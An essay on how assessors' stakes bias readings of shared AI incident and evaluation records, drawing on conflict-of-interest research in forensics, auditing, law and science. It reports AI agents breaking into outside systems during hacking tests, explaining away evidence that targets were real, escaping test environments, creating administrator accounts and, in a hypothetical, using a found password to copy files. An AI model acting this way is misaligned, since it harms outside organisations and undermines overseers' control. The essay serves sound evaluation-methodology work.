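# How an Assessor's Stake Affects the Reading of Shared Incident and Evaluation Data

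## What an assessor's stake is and where it can act

Companies that build AI systems, and the outside groups that test them, keep records of what those systems do. A record is a log, transcript, incident report or test result that more than one assessor can examine. An assessor is whoever draws a conclusion from a record, whether a person, a team, an organisation or, increasingly, another AI model. These conclusions may lead a company to delay a release or a regulator to open an inquiry.

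Many assessors have a stake in what they conclude. A stake is anything they stand to gain, lose or defend through the conclusion, such as money, a job, a friendship or a reputation. Every assessor makes mistakes when reading records, but a stake may cause interpretive bias, meaning that the mistakes mostly lean in the same direction.

In 2026 Anthropic published two assessments of the same test transcripts and reached different conclusions. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how the company's Claude models broke into the real computer systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking skill. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. Anthropic judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure",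 the harness being the software around a model in a test. In September it published a second assessment, which found misalignment: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had taken harmful actions to finish the task. Anthropic's stake in how its models look was much the same both times, so the stake alone cannot explain the change.

Medicine has worked on this problem for longer. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income or recognition, will unduly influence judgement about a primary interest, such as sound research. For someone reading AI records, the primary interest is getting the answer right, and the stake is the secondary one. On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not the stake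 has influenced the assessor, so saying that an assessor has a conflict is not a judgement of their character.

### Kinds of stake

Accountants check the books of clients who pay them, and the international board that writes their code of ethics sorts the threats to their judgement into self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation (IESBA, 2025). The stakes of people who assess AI systems mostly fit these categories.

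An assessor's most obvious stake is payment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies sometimes commission and pay for outside evaluations of their own models. Payment can also come in kind. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of its free credits to run the models that helped them analyse the data. This is a weak stake because the credits went into the investigation itself.

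A career stake is easiest to see when a boss pressures someone. IESBA gives the example of an accountant who faces dismissal over a disagreement about how to report financial information. A safety tester whose manager has already announced the release date is in much the same position.

Liability can create reasons to favor either strict or lenient assessments. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, raises the possibility that courts will hold AI auditors liable for false assurance, as they can in finance. That possibility gives auditors a reason to be strict. A developer may have a reason to want leniency, because under a Connecticut law of May 2026, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, a company that passes verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

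Outside evaluators who take no money from companies still need those companies to give them access. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an evaluation group that is funded by donations and says it discloses the conflicts of interest it cannot remove. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues disclose that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

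Friendship is a less visible stake, and an evaluator may be reading the work of a former flatmate. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with the companies' staff, and Kalkar and colleagues cite earlier research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups.

An assessor who has already taken a public position has that position to defend. After July, anyone at Anthropic who reopened the transcripts was also re-examining a published statement, which is close to what IESBA means by self-review. A critic on the other side, who has warned for years that AI agents will break out of their tests, also has a public position to defend. Other assessors are hired by one side, such as an expert retained by a company's lawyers to read the logs for a lawsuit. The danger is that the expert will promote the client's position until objectivity suffers, which IESBA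 calls advocacy.

Most rules deal with money. The National Academies say this is because money is easier to count and regulate than friendship or ambition, and they do not claim that it corrupts more.

### Six steps from record to conclusion

An assessor makes six decisions to get from a folder of logs to a conclusion such as "this model is safe to release," and each leaves room for a lenient or a severe reading.

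The assessor has to decide which records to examine. A lenient assessor examines only the records where trouble has already turned up, while a severe one includes anything slightly suspicious and counts a missing log against the developer. In July Anthropic's reviewers searched 141,006 test runs and found the three break-ins. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth break-in while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity, though nobody could have known that before the scan.

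Coding means assigning each record to a category, such as serious or not serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from 31 August 2026, separates sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw to get out of a sealed test environment, from sandbox misconfigurations. In the tests that ran inside its own sandbox tooling, the company found no model breaking out to outside resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. If a model leaves the sandbox through a misconfiguration, a lenient coder records a misconfiguration, while a severe coder, who thinks the model should have stayed inside, records an escape and so raises the number of escapes above zero.

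Assigning a cause is hard because most events have several. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors of that public collection a but-for test, in which they consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The test works for deciding whether an AI system played a part in the harm, but it does not identify the main cause. In Claude's case, the harm required both the open connection, which let Claude reach others, and Claude's persistence. A lenient assessor who names the connection and a severe one who names the persistence are therefore both naming a real cause.

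Next the assessor counts the cases. Four of the runs in Anthropic's July report hit the same organisation, so the total was either three incidents or six runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which sounds small. A lenient assessor merges the repeats and divides by all the runs searched, while a severe one counts each run and divides only by the far smaller number of runs in which a model was actually on the live internet.

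The total is then compared with a decision threshold, the value or finding at which a conclusion triggers an action. Anthropic floated a draft bill to the US Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act under it only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, measured as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody can calculate deaths or damage precisely for an attack that has not happened. If the plausible range runs from 20 deaths to 200, a lenient assessor takes the middle of the more reassuring scenarios, while a severe one plans for the top of the range.

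The last place a stake can act is the wording. The Hugging Face investigators checked whether agents had edited or deleted entries in the main message board they used to coordinate. They saw no attempt succeed and thought it unlikely that any had materially altered the data, but could not rule it out. An assessor could make this finding sound milder by reporting only the first point, or more serious by opening with the last. OpenAI influenced this step too, since it could redact non-public information, and Wijk and colleagues adjusted emphasis and tone after its feedback.

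### One log entry, three honest readings

Suppose a company tests an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use tools without step-by-step instruction. The task is to repair a program that will not start. The agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file. Nobody gave it the password, and the instructions do not mention it. The agent uses the password to log in to a storage server and starts copying files. After 200 files, the server's rate limit, a cap on each user's requests per minute, blocks it. The agent tries twice more, gives up and reports that it could not repair the program.

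One assessor calls this a fault of the test setup. Somebody left a live password in a file the agent had to read, and the instructions set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic reasoned similarly in July, when it thought clearer instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The assessor's remedy is to delete the password and rewrite the instructions.

Another assessor reads the entry as misbehaviour that was contained. Finding a password in a file did not give the agent permission to use it, and a competent human contractor would have asked. But a limit held, and no files left the test environment. This assessor would count the entry twice, once as bad conduct by the agent and once as a control that worked.

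A third calls it a serious incident because the agent did not stop on its own, and a more patient agent would have copied everything. The rate limit would not have prevented this, since it caps speed and does not check whether a user has permission.

The incident database has a related rule. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm when something outside the system prevented the damage, as when a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot. They usually do not count a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down. If engineers installed the rate limit to contain agents, the log entry resembles the robot that shuts itself down. If they installed it years ago to keep the server from overloading, it contained the agent only by luck. The guide would probably exclude the entry in either case, since by default it leaves out failures that stay inside testing. That exclusion suits a public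 archive of harm but is less useful to a company deciding whether to give this agent more access next month.

More facts would narrow the gap, such as whether the server held real customers' data, whether the agent's written reasoning mentioned permission, and what the agent does if the test runs again. The last matters more than it may seem to. One of the models in the Anthropic case broke off its attack when it realised that the target was real, which looked reassuring. But when Anthropic restarted that model from points in the transcript, it carried on attacking in most of the new runs.

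Each of the three readings suits different assessors, even within one company. The engineer who left the password in the file has a reason to blame the agent, while their colleagues who trained the agent have a reason to blame the exposed password. An outside evaluator who hopes to be invited back may settle on contained misbehaviour, which sounds responsible and is unlikely to offend anyone.

### Bias, error, information and values

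Disagreement over a record is weak evidence of bias, because at least three other things produce it.

Random error is the simplest kind. People misread timestamps and get tired. These errors fall in both directions, which makes them recognisable. Suppose two assessors code 200 log entries and differ on 20. If random error caused all the differences, each assessor would give the milder code about half the time. If the same assessor is milder in 19 of the 20, random error is a poor explanation, because it would produce a result at least that lopsided towards that assessor only about once in 50,000 tries. This pattern is called directional disagreement. It does not show which assessor is wrong, or why.

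Different information can produce the same pattern, and it accounts for much of the change between Anthropic's July and September assessments. The July assessment relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. For the September assessment, researchers re-ran the models from chosen points with altered evidence and examined their internal activity. They found that making the situation look more real barely changed the behavior of one model, Claude Mythos 5, until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims in July and attributed them to its wish to disclose quickly. The company's stake may also have made Claude's own account easier to accept, but we can't determine that from the published material.

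Two assessors who agree on every fact about the password can still disagree, because their values differ, about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of something worse is tolerable in a research tool. The National Academies distinguish such disagreements from conflicts of interest. Their example is a doctor who must weigh a patient's confidentiality against protecting someone else from the patient's contagious disease. Both duties are legitimate, and neither serves the doctor's private gain. Kalkar and colleagues likewise allow evaluators to hold views about AI, provided that those views do not predetermine the findings. In practice, values and stake are hard to separate, because people who worry a lot about AI risk tend to take jobs looking for it, and both then push them toward the same conclusions.

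### Bias without dishonesty

An assessor can consistently favor one conclusion without writing a false sentence. The National Academies note that a secondary interest may influence people who are not conscious of it, and each of the six steps involves close calls that it can affect. Suppose a neutral assessor would count 100 episodes. A lenient one leaves out a fifth of them when choosing records, codes a fifth of the remainder as minor, blames the test setup for a fifth of what is left, and merges a fifth of the rest as repeats. The count falls from 100 to 80, 64, 51 and then 41, and the assessor could defend each decision. If the threshold for pausing a release is 50, the release goes ahead.

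An assessor with a stake can still be right. Companies that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving, as NTIA observes, but they also have better access to the relevant material. Wijk and colleagues had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI but still reported that about 700 of its agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic itself gave the harsher reading of its models.

People questioned about a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge the decision, not their interests. The National Academies answer that most people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and that experts may be able to do so only after the harm is done. This answer is persuasive for a doctor's prescription but less so for a log file, which a second assessor with a different stake can open and recode. Such recoding also lets researchers measure how a stake affects a conclusion.

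## Evidence that a stake changes what people conclude

Experts hired by the prosecution and the defence often disagree about the same offender after reading the same file. Their stake may have changed their conclusions, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out that lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them, so the two may have disagreed before anyone hired them. Similarly, if an AI developer's safety staff read a log more leniently than outsiders do, the job may have changed how they read, or the developer may have hired people who were already relaxed about AI.

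Researchers avoid this problem by giving everyone the same material and choosing at random who works for whom. The groups should then differ only in their stake, so if one group's conclusions consistently lean one way, the stake is the likely cause.

### Experts who believed one side had hired them

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same four offender files. They deceived some into believing they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. The files came from real past cases, according to Big Think. All the experts scored them with two well-researched risk-assessment instruments, which are sets of scoring rules for judging how dangerous an offender is.

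Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Other gaps were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues claim the effect only for some experts. Still, these were practising professionals using instruments designed to limit personal judgement.

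In the Association for Psychological Science's article *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie said that he and his colleagues were surprised by how easily they found the effect. Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts the scores to compare, but the experts still believed in their own neutrality, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, described the profession's attitude to the magazine as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me".

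### Auditors and paid advisers

Auditing a company's accounts is much like checking a developer's incident report. The company proposes an accounting treatment, and the auditor decides whether the rules allow it. Auditors rarely work out the accounts from scratch.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five short accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four biggest US firms, who had five years' experience on average. Each case involved a choice that the accounting rules did not clearly settle, such as whether a company should record some revenue now or later. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

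That gap of eight percentage points is about 0.37 standard deviations, less than half the largest gap among the forensic experts. If the employer made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one in 27 such experiments, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The auditors' own figures for each case also favoured the company when it was the client, but not by enough to rule out chance.

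The experiment may understate the effect. The client was hypothetical, and the auditors didn't have to justify their decisions to it. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which probably put the auditors on guard. They had also all recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that its collapse reflected badly on them. But the experiment could also overstate the effect, because a wrong approval in a hypothetical case has no consequences, whereas a real one can lead to a lawsuit. Moore and colleagues also varied whether auditors worked out their own figure before or after judging the company's, and the order made no detectable difference.

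The auditor experiment could not separate loyalty to a client from hope of payment, so Moore and colleagues ran two more, each with 112 members of the public. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same information about a company that was for sale. The advisers first reported to their clients, then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be impartial in this valuation. In the experiment that varied their pay, they also earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

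Advisers' private valuations still favoured their clients. In one experiment, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers received a flat $9, some earned more if the client got a better price, and some could win extra money from the client afterwards. The bias did not differ significantly between these groups. In the other experiment, everyone received the flat fee, but some advisers never met their client while others spent a few minutes chatting with them about hometowns and hobbies. The gap was again large, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their client were less biased, but the difference was not statistically significant.

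These experiments show that a role can bias people who gain nothing from the bias. Declining a fee, as Wijk and colleagues did when they investigated OpenAI's agents, therefore removes only part of an evaluator's stake. The experiments were too small to show that money matters less than relationships, although people often cite them as evidence for this. Each combination of role and pay had only about nine advisers, so a moderate effect of pay could easily have gone unnoticed.

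The effect of the role remained when Moore and colleagues adjusted for the client's public valuation. This adjustment matters because advisers' private figures tracked their clients' public ones quite closely, which could mean that advisers saw the client's figure first and stayed near it.

The advisers recognized that their role had biased them but underestimated by how much. In the pay experiment, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'. Sellers' advisers put the effect at $890,000, less than a third of their actual distance from the professors' figure. In the acquaintance experiment, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were. An assessor's sincere assurance that a conflict has not affected the work is therefore weak evidence that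 it hasn't.

### Learning the role before or after reading

A stake could affect someone's judgment while they read the evidence, or only afterwards, when they decide what to say. A series of experiments about a road accident was designed to distinguish these possibilities.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the first study, from 1993, which gave 160 students a 27-page file from a real lawsuit in Texas. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision that no witness saw. The driver admitted drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicted on whether he was impaired. The motorcyclist's claim for pain and suffering looked inflated. The students took the part of one side or the other and guessed what a judge would award. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed $14,527 more than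 those playing the driver, and put a fair settlement $17,709 higher. The actual award was $30,560, so the two sides' guesses differed by almost half that amount.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995) tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. Some participants learned their role before reading the case file, according to Autor's MIT lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Others read the file, guessed the award and named a fair settlement before learning their role. Both groups then bargained for the same money and were charged legal fees for every five minutes they failed to agree. People who knew their role while reading were further apart on what was fair, and their talks broke down more often. Since both groups had the same stake while bargaining, this suggests that it is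 easier to read a file in a biased way than to abandon an unbiased view already formed. Studies comparing blinded and unblinded assessors are based on the same idea.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers and found a much smaller effect. Fewer pairs again settled when people knew their roles first, but a Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well the data fit competing explanations, mostly supported there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call their replication successful, which is generous, though the result was in the same direction as the original.

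The effect of timing on whether people settled shrank, but the simpler finding, that people given a side come to believe in it, has more support. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, followed law students who argued mock appeals for a randomly assigned side. Afterwards, the students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured their assigned side. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found a substantial bias in law students' predictions within 40 minutes of giving them a side. The bias did not shrink when students were reminded that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy.

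One remedy that did seem to work was having people list the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the accident file to 98 business students and asked half of them to do this before guessing the award. The two sides' guesses were $21,783 apart without the list and $4,676 apart with it, and the smaller gap could have been chance. Only 4% of pairs failed to settle with the list, compared with 35% without it.

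The result may have another explanation, because the instructions, which Stark and Milyavsky reproduce, told students that plaintiffs' answers typically run $20,000 above defendants'. A student could have corrected for that gap without thinking about weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues had found earlier that telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponent and not in themselves. That finding counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

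Stark and Milyavsky tested a milder version of the instructions on 468 law students acting as lawyers for the two sides. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the award, but their views of a fair settlement stayed biased. Stark and Milyavsky also report that other researchers could not reproduce the benefit with practising lawyers on real cases, and suspected this was because lawyers have more invested in a real case. So asking a developer's reviewers to list reasons why an incident might be serious takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

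### How far analysts differ with no money at stake

The experiments so far compare groups whose stakes differ. Analysts can also disagree widely when none of them has anything to gain.

In a study published in 2022, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke gave the same survey data to 71 teams, 158 researchers in all. Each team tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models. Some estimates showed that immigration strongly reduced support and others that it strongly increased it, but most were near zero. No two teams made all the same major decisions or arrived at the same set of numbers.

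An earlier study on a narrower topic had similar results. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues had 29 teams use the same data to examine whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The analysts' prior beliefs did not readily explain why their findings differed.

Breznau and colleagues likewise reported at first that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the spread in the immigration results. Four years later, in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) concluded that the researchers' views on immigration did matter. They used a question the organisers had put to every researcher before the analysis began, which asked whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Anti-immigration teams found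 a significant negative effect of immigration on support for social programmes in 11.9% of their models, compared with 2.8% for pro-immigration teams. The two groups' average estimates differed only slightly in the raw data, but after adjustment for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, the gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of all estimates to the 63rd.

The first analysis missed this because it looked for an effect of ideology among teams that made similar technical choices. Borjas and Breznau argue that ideology works through those choices, so holding them fixed hides its effect. The same mistake is easy to make with incident records. Suppose a developer's staff are lenient because they leave out doubtful logs and merge repeated incidents. An analyst who compares them only with outsiders who did the same will find no leniency. In the immigration data,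 five research decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the two camps. Other participants, who scored each team's methods without knowing whose they were, rated the methods of teams at both ends of the political range below those of the moderates.

Auspurg and Brüderl challenged the new finding almost immediately in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They reproduced the numbers, then found a coding error that had effectively dropped 80 results from four teams. Those results went against the ideology hypothesis, and once they were restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau had also chosen a different outcome measure and weighting from the original study. When Auspurg and Brüderl used the original ones, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

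This dataset therefore does not prove that ideology had an influence. The effect was fragile even before the correction, since few teams were anti-immigration and the large gap appeared only after adjusting for academic discipline. Ideology may still have had an influence, because a test with so few teams can miss a real effect.

Teams are known to reach different conclusions from the same data. If a developer counts 40 serious incidents in a set of logs and an outside evaluator counts 70, the difference may not come from the developer's stake, because two outsiders with nothing at stake might have differed by as much.

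### Company ties and published reviews

Experiments are short and their stakes are small. Published research offers larger stakes, at the price of weaker proof about cause.

Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They found that 94% of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews. They also considered each article's quality, topic, year and peer review status, but only the industry tie predicted the conclusion.

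A gap that wide is far beyond ordinary disagreement between analysts. But tobacco companies could choose whom to support and had strong reason to choose scientists who already doubted the harm, so the gap alone doesn't show that their money changed anyone's mind. A review is unreliable in either case, though the remedy differs. Changing how assessors are paid may help if the money sways their conclusions. If companies pick assessors who already agree with them, someone other than the company needs to choose the assessors.

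*Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses* (Yank, Rennie and Bero, 2007) examined 124 meta-analyses of blood-pressure drug trials. It found that financial ties to a single drug company were associated with conclusions that favoured the company's drug, but not with favourable results. Among the meta-analyses with such ties, 55% had favourable results and 92% had favourable conclusions.

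This comparison is harder to explain away because the results and the conclusion come from the same paper. A company might sponsor research only on its best drugs, but that would improve the results as well as the conclusions. The researchers may still have been enthusiasts before the company found them. Either way, the slant was in the wording, and readers could have avoided most of it by going straight to the numbers. Doing so is also useful with an AI developer's safety report, if the report includes enough numbers to check the summary.

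### How a stake gets into a reading

Psychologists have several explanations for these results, and some have better evidence than others.

The best-supported finding is that people examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. In a classic experiment that Borjas and Breznau describe, psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that in one the activists had higher well-being than other students, and in the other they had lower. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript more favorably when the activists had higher well-being. Norwegian researchers later reviewed a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups, and rated the same research design more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left.

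The accident experiments fit this explanation. Participants in the 1993 study remembered more of the arguments for their own side and expected a judge to find those arguments stronger. In Hippel and Hoeppner's replication, participants' self-serving weighing of arguments statistically accounted for the whole effect of knowing their role. Listing weaknesses may work because it makes people look at evidence they would otherwise pass over. A reviewer of AI logs can weigh evidence this way without noticing. For example, they might check every alarming transcript for a fault in the test setup but none of the reassuring ones, even though such a fault can make a model look safe as easily as dangerous.

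Bias of this kind can affect a simple count. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each team's supporters counted fewer fouls by their own side than the other team's supporters did. The loyalties were not randomly assigned, but it is hard to see what else would make both groups err in their own side's favour.

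Another explanation is that assessors gradually accommodate a client. They give way on one small point, and after defending that decision they find the next concession easier. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who have argued for a client change their private beliefs to match, to avoid thinking of themselves as hypocrites. The advisers in their research reported to the client before giving a private valuation, which is consistent with this explanation. But the auditors favoured the company without having argued for anything, so the explanation cannot account for all of the bias.

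The hope of repeat business made advisers less likely to endorse their client's valuation as it stood. Only 17% of those who could win future work did so, compared with about half of the rest. But two-thirds of the changes proposed by those who could win future work moved the price further in the client's favour. An evaluator can likewise disagree with a developer often and still serve its interests.

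Spamann's 40-minute experiment shows that bias can arise quickly, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether it grows over years of working with the same company. That is the more important gap in the evidence for AI evaluators who depend on a handful of developers for access.

A stake may also affect which defensible method people choose. The most direct evidence for this, Borjas and Breznau's paper, is now in doubt. The remaining evidence is mostly a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*. Negotiators on both sides named the school districts they considered comparable to their own, and each side tended to choose districts that suited its case. Autor notes that the negotiators may have been posturing, that something else may have driven both their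 choices and their disputes, and that the study was not an experiment.

The explanation that fits AI records most naturally has some of the weakest evidence. The six steps from record to conclusion give an assessor far more discretion than a student has with a 27-page file. A stake very likely affects those steps at least sometimes, but researchers have not yet measured how much.

### From students to professional reviewers

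Most participants in these experiments were students who spent about an hour on an unfamiliar task, and professionals might do better. Moore and colleagues' amateur advisers did lean by more than a standard deviation, which was further than either the auditors or the forensic experts, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

Experience alone does not seem to protect people much. The auditors' years in the job made no difference to their answers. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, in which lawyers and clients commonly turned down settlement offers that were better than what they later got in court. Plaintiffs made this mistake in 61% of cases and defendants in 24%, but the defendants' mistakes cost much more, $1.14 million on average. Lawyers with more years of practice did no better. The study covers only cases that reached trial, so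 it leaves out cases in which people judged well and settled, but the lawyers in it had real money and reputations at risk.

Babcock and colleagues explain why experience might not correct the bias. To discover it, a lawyer would have to lose repeatedly by more than expected, and then blame their own judgement instead of the judges'. Reviewers of AI incidents get even less feedback, because they usually don't find out whether they were right to dismiss a worrying transcript as a test fault.

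Rewarding accuracy has not helped much either. Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment that offered students €100 for correctly predicting a court's ruling in a mock criminal case, but the students remained biased towards their own side. More information may not help, and could make the bias worse. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that negotiators' self-serving views of what was fair grew stronger when they had more background material. AI logs can be very long, which gives each side more material to choose from.

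Unlike the participants, professional reviewers can take weeks, work to written criteria and argue with colleagues. They can also rerun a model to test a disputed reading, which is impossible with a road accident. These differences could reduce the bias considerably. Few field experiments have changed the stakes of working professionals, but one in Gujarat, India, did so with environmental auditors.

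The auditors' result currently gives the best rough estimate of how large the effect is. If it carried over to AI records, a reviewer working for the developer would excuse about eight more incidents in every hundred than one working for an outside investor. But Moore and colleagues chose cases that the rules did not settle. A reviewer has less room to excuse an agent that plainly deleted a customer's database, so the figure would apply at most to borderline incidents, and its effect on a final count would depend on how many of those there were.

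## When developers and contractors review their own records

The people who know most about an AI system's records usually work for the company that built it. They know which strange errors turn up every week and which are new, they hold the complete logs, and they can stop a test while it is running. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. By 30 July, Anthropic had searched its own test runs for anything similar and published the results. No outside group could have done this in nine days because none had the transcripts.

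Insiders can also repair what they find. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, the company's engineers disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to pass messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, all in the first hours of 20 July. Staff later reviewed the written reasoning from earlier training and test runs to see how the behaviour had developed. The agents were taking a hacking test, so an outsider with the same logs might not have known which of their actions were part of the task.

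Developers and contractors who review their own records are under pressures that outsiders mostly escape. Stopping a test causes delay, and a release may be waiting for the results. Lawsuits are another worry. OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, so some of the people checking its findings worked for a client with a legal position to protect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, notes that the prospect of a fine can deter the people responsible from coming forward. Engineers also take pride in what they build, and few enjoy reporting that their own safeguards failed.

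Habit also affects how engineers read their own records, and it is harder to notice than the other influences. Most odd behaviour in a test has an ordinary cause, such as a missing file or a wrong network setting. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that a model can solve every training task in the intended way. An engineer who has traced fifty oddities to a faulty setup will suspect the setup again the next time, and will usually be right. But once the engineer has fixed the setup, nobody has much reason to ask why the model looked for the flaw.

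### The Patriot missile in the Gulf War

The US Army developed the Patriot missile to shoot down aircraft and modified it in the late 1980s to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews engaged about 44 of them, launching at least one Patriot at each. This was the first use of missile defence in combat.

The Army and Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor, responded well at first. Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly further, which also made them faster than the missiles the Patriot could handle. Testifying to Congress for its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Davis (1992) said in *Operation Desert Storm* that the Army and Raytheon had adapted the software in less than a week.

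After the war, the same organisations worked out how often the missile had succeeded. The review team had nine officials from the Patriot program office and related Army offices, plus Raytheon staff, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis.

Official claims about the Patriot's success in the Gulf War kept shrinking. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the US forces, once put its record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) gives the Army's official success rate as 96% in March 1991, 69% in May 1991 and 59% (26 successes in 44 engagements) in April 1992. If the early errors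 had been random, some of the corrections should have raised the rate. The Army deserves some credit for making the largest cut before the public dispute had really begun.

GAO examined the records behind the Army's claim that the Patriot had a success rate of about 70%. One was a spreadsheet that an Army manager had compiled from telephone calls to keep up with events. In several instances, crews had reported destroying more Scud warheads than there were Scuds. The manager told GAO that he had never meant the spreadsheet to analyze the Patriot's performance. The Army also relied on an engineer's draft report about damage on the ground. The engineer spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and always reached the sites days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. His report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, but the Army cited it for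 all of them.

The draft assumed that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead in the air unless somebody found warhead damage on the ground. Davis called this assumption improper because some units had never looked for damage. The draft therefore counted a success whether a unit had searched and found nothing or had not searched at all. Many of the Scuds that the Army listed as kills had come down in the desert, in the sea or in thinly populated areas, according to the House committee, so even a unit that looked could easily have missed the damage.

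The Army's reading differed from the others on this coding rule. Assessors with no stake in the missile went through much the same records and counted far fewer successes. The Army had high confidence in 11 of its kills. GAO's fuller report from that September, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a Scud, for about four of them. Steven Hildreth, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told the House committee that the Army's own 1991 data would support a claim of only one destroyed warhead. GAO concluded that the data could not settle whether the Patriot had worked, whereas the Army had scored nearly every engagement as a success or a failure, however poor the data.

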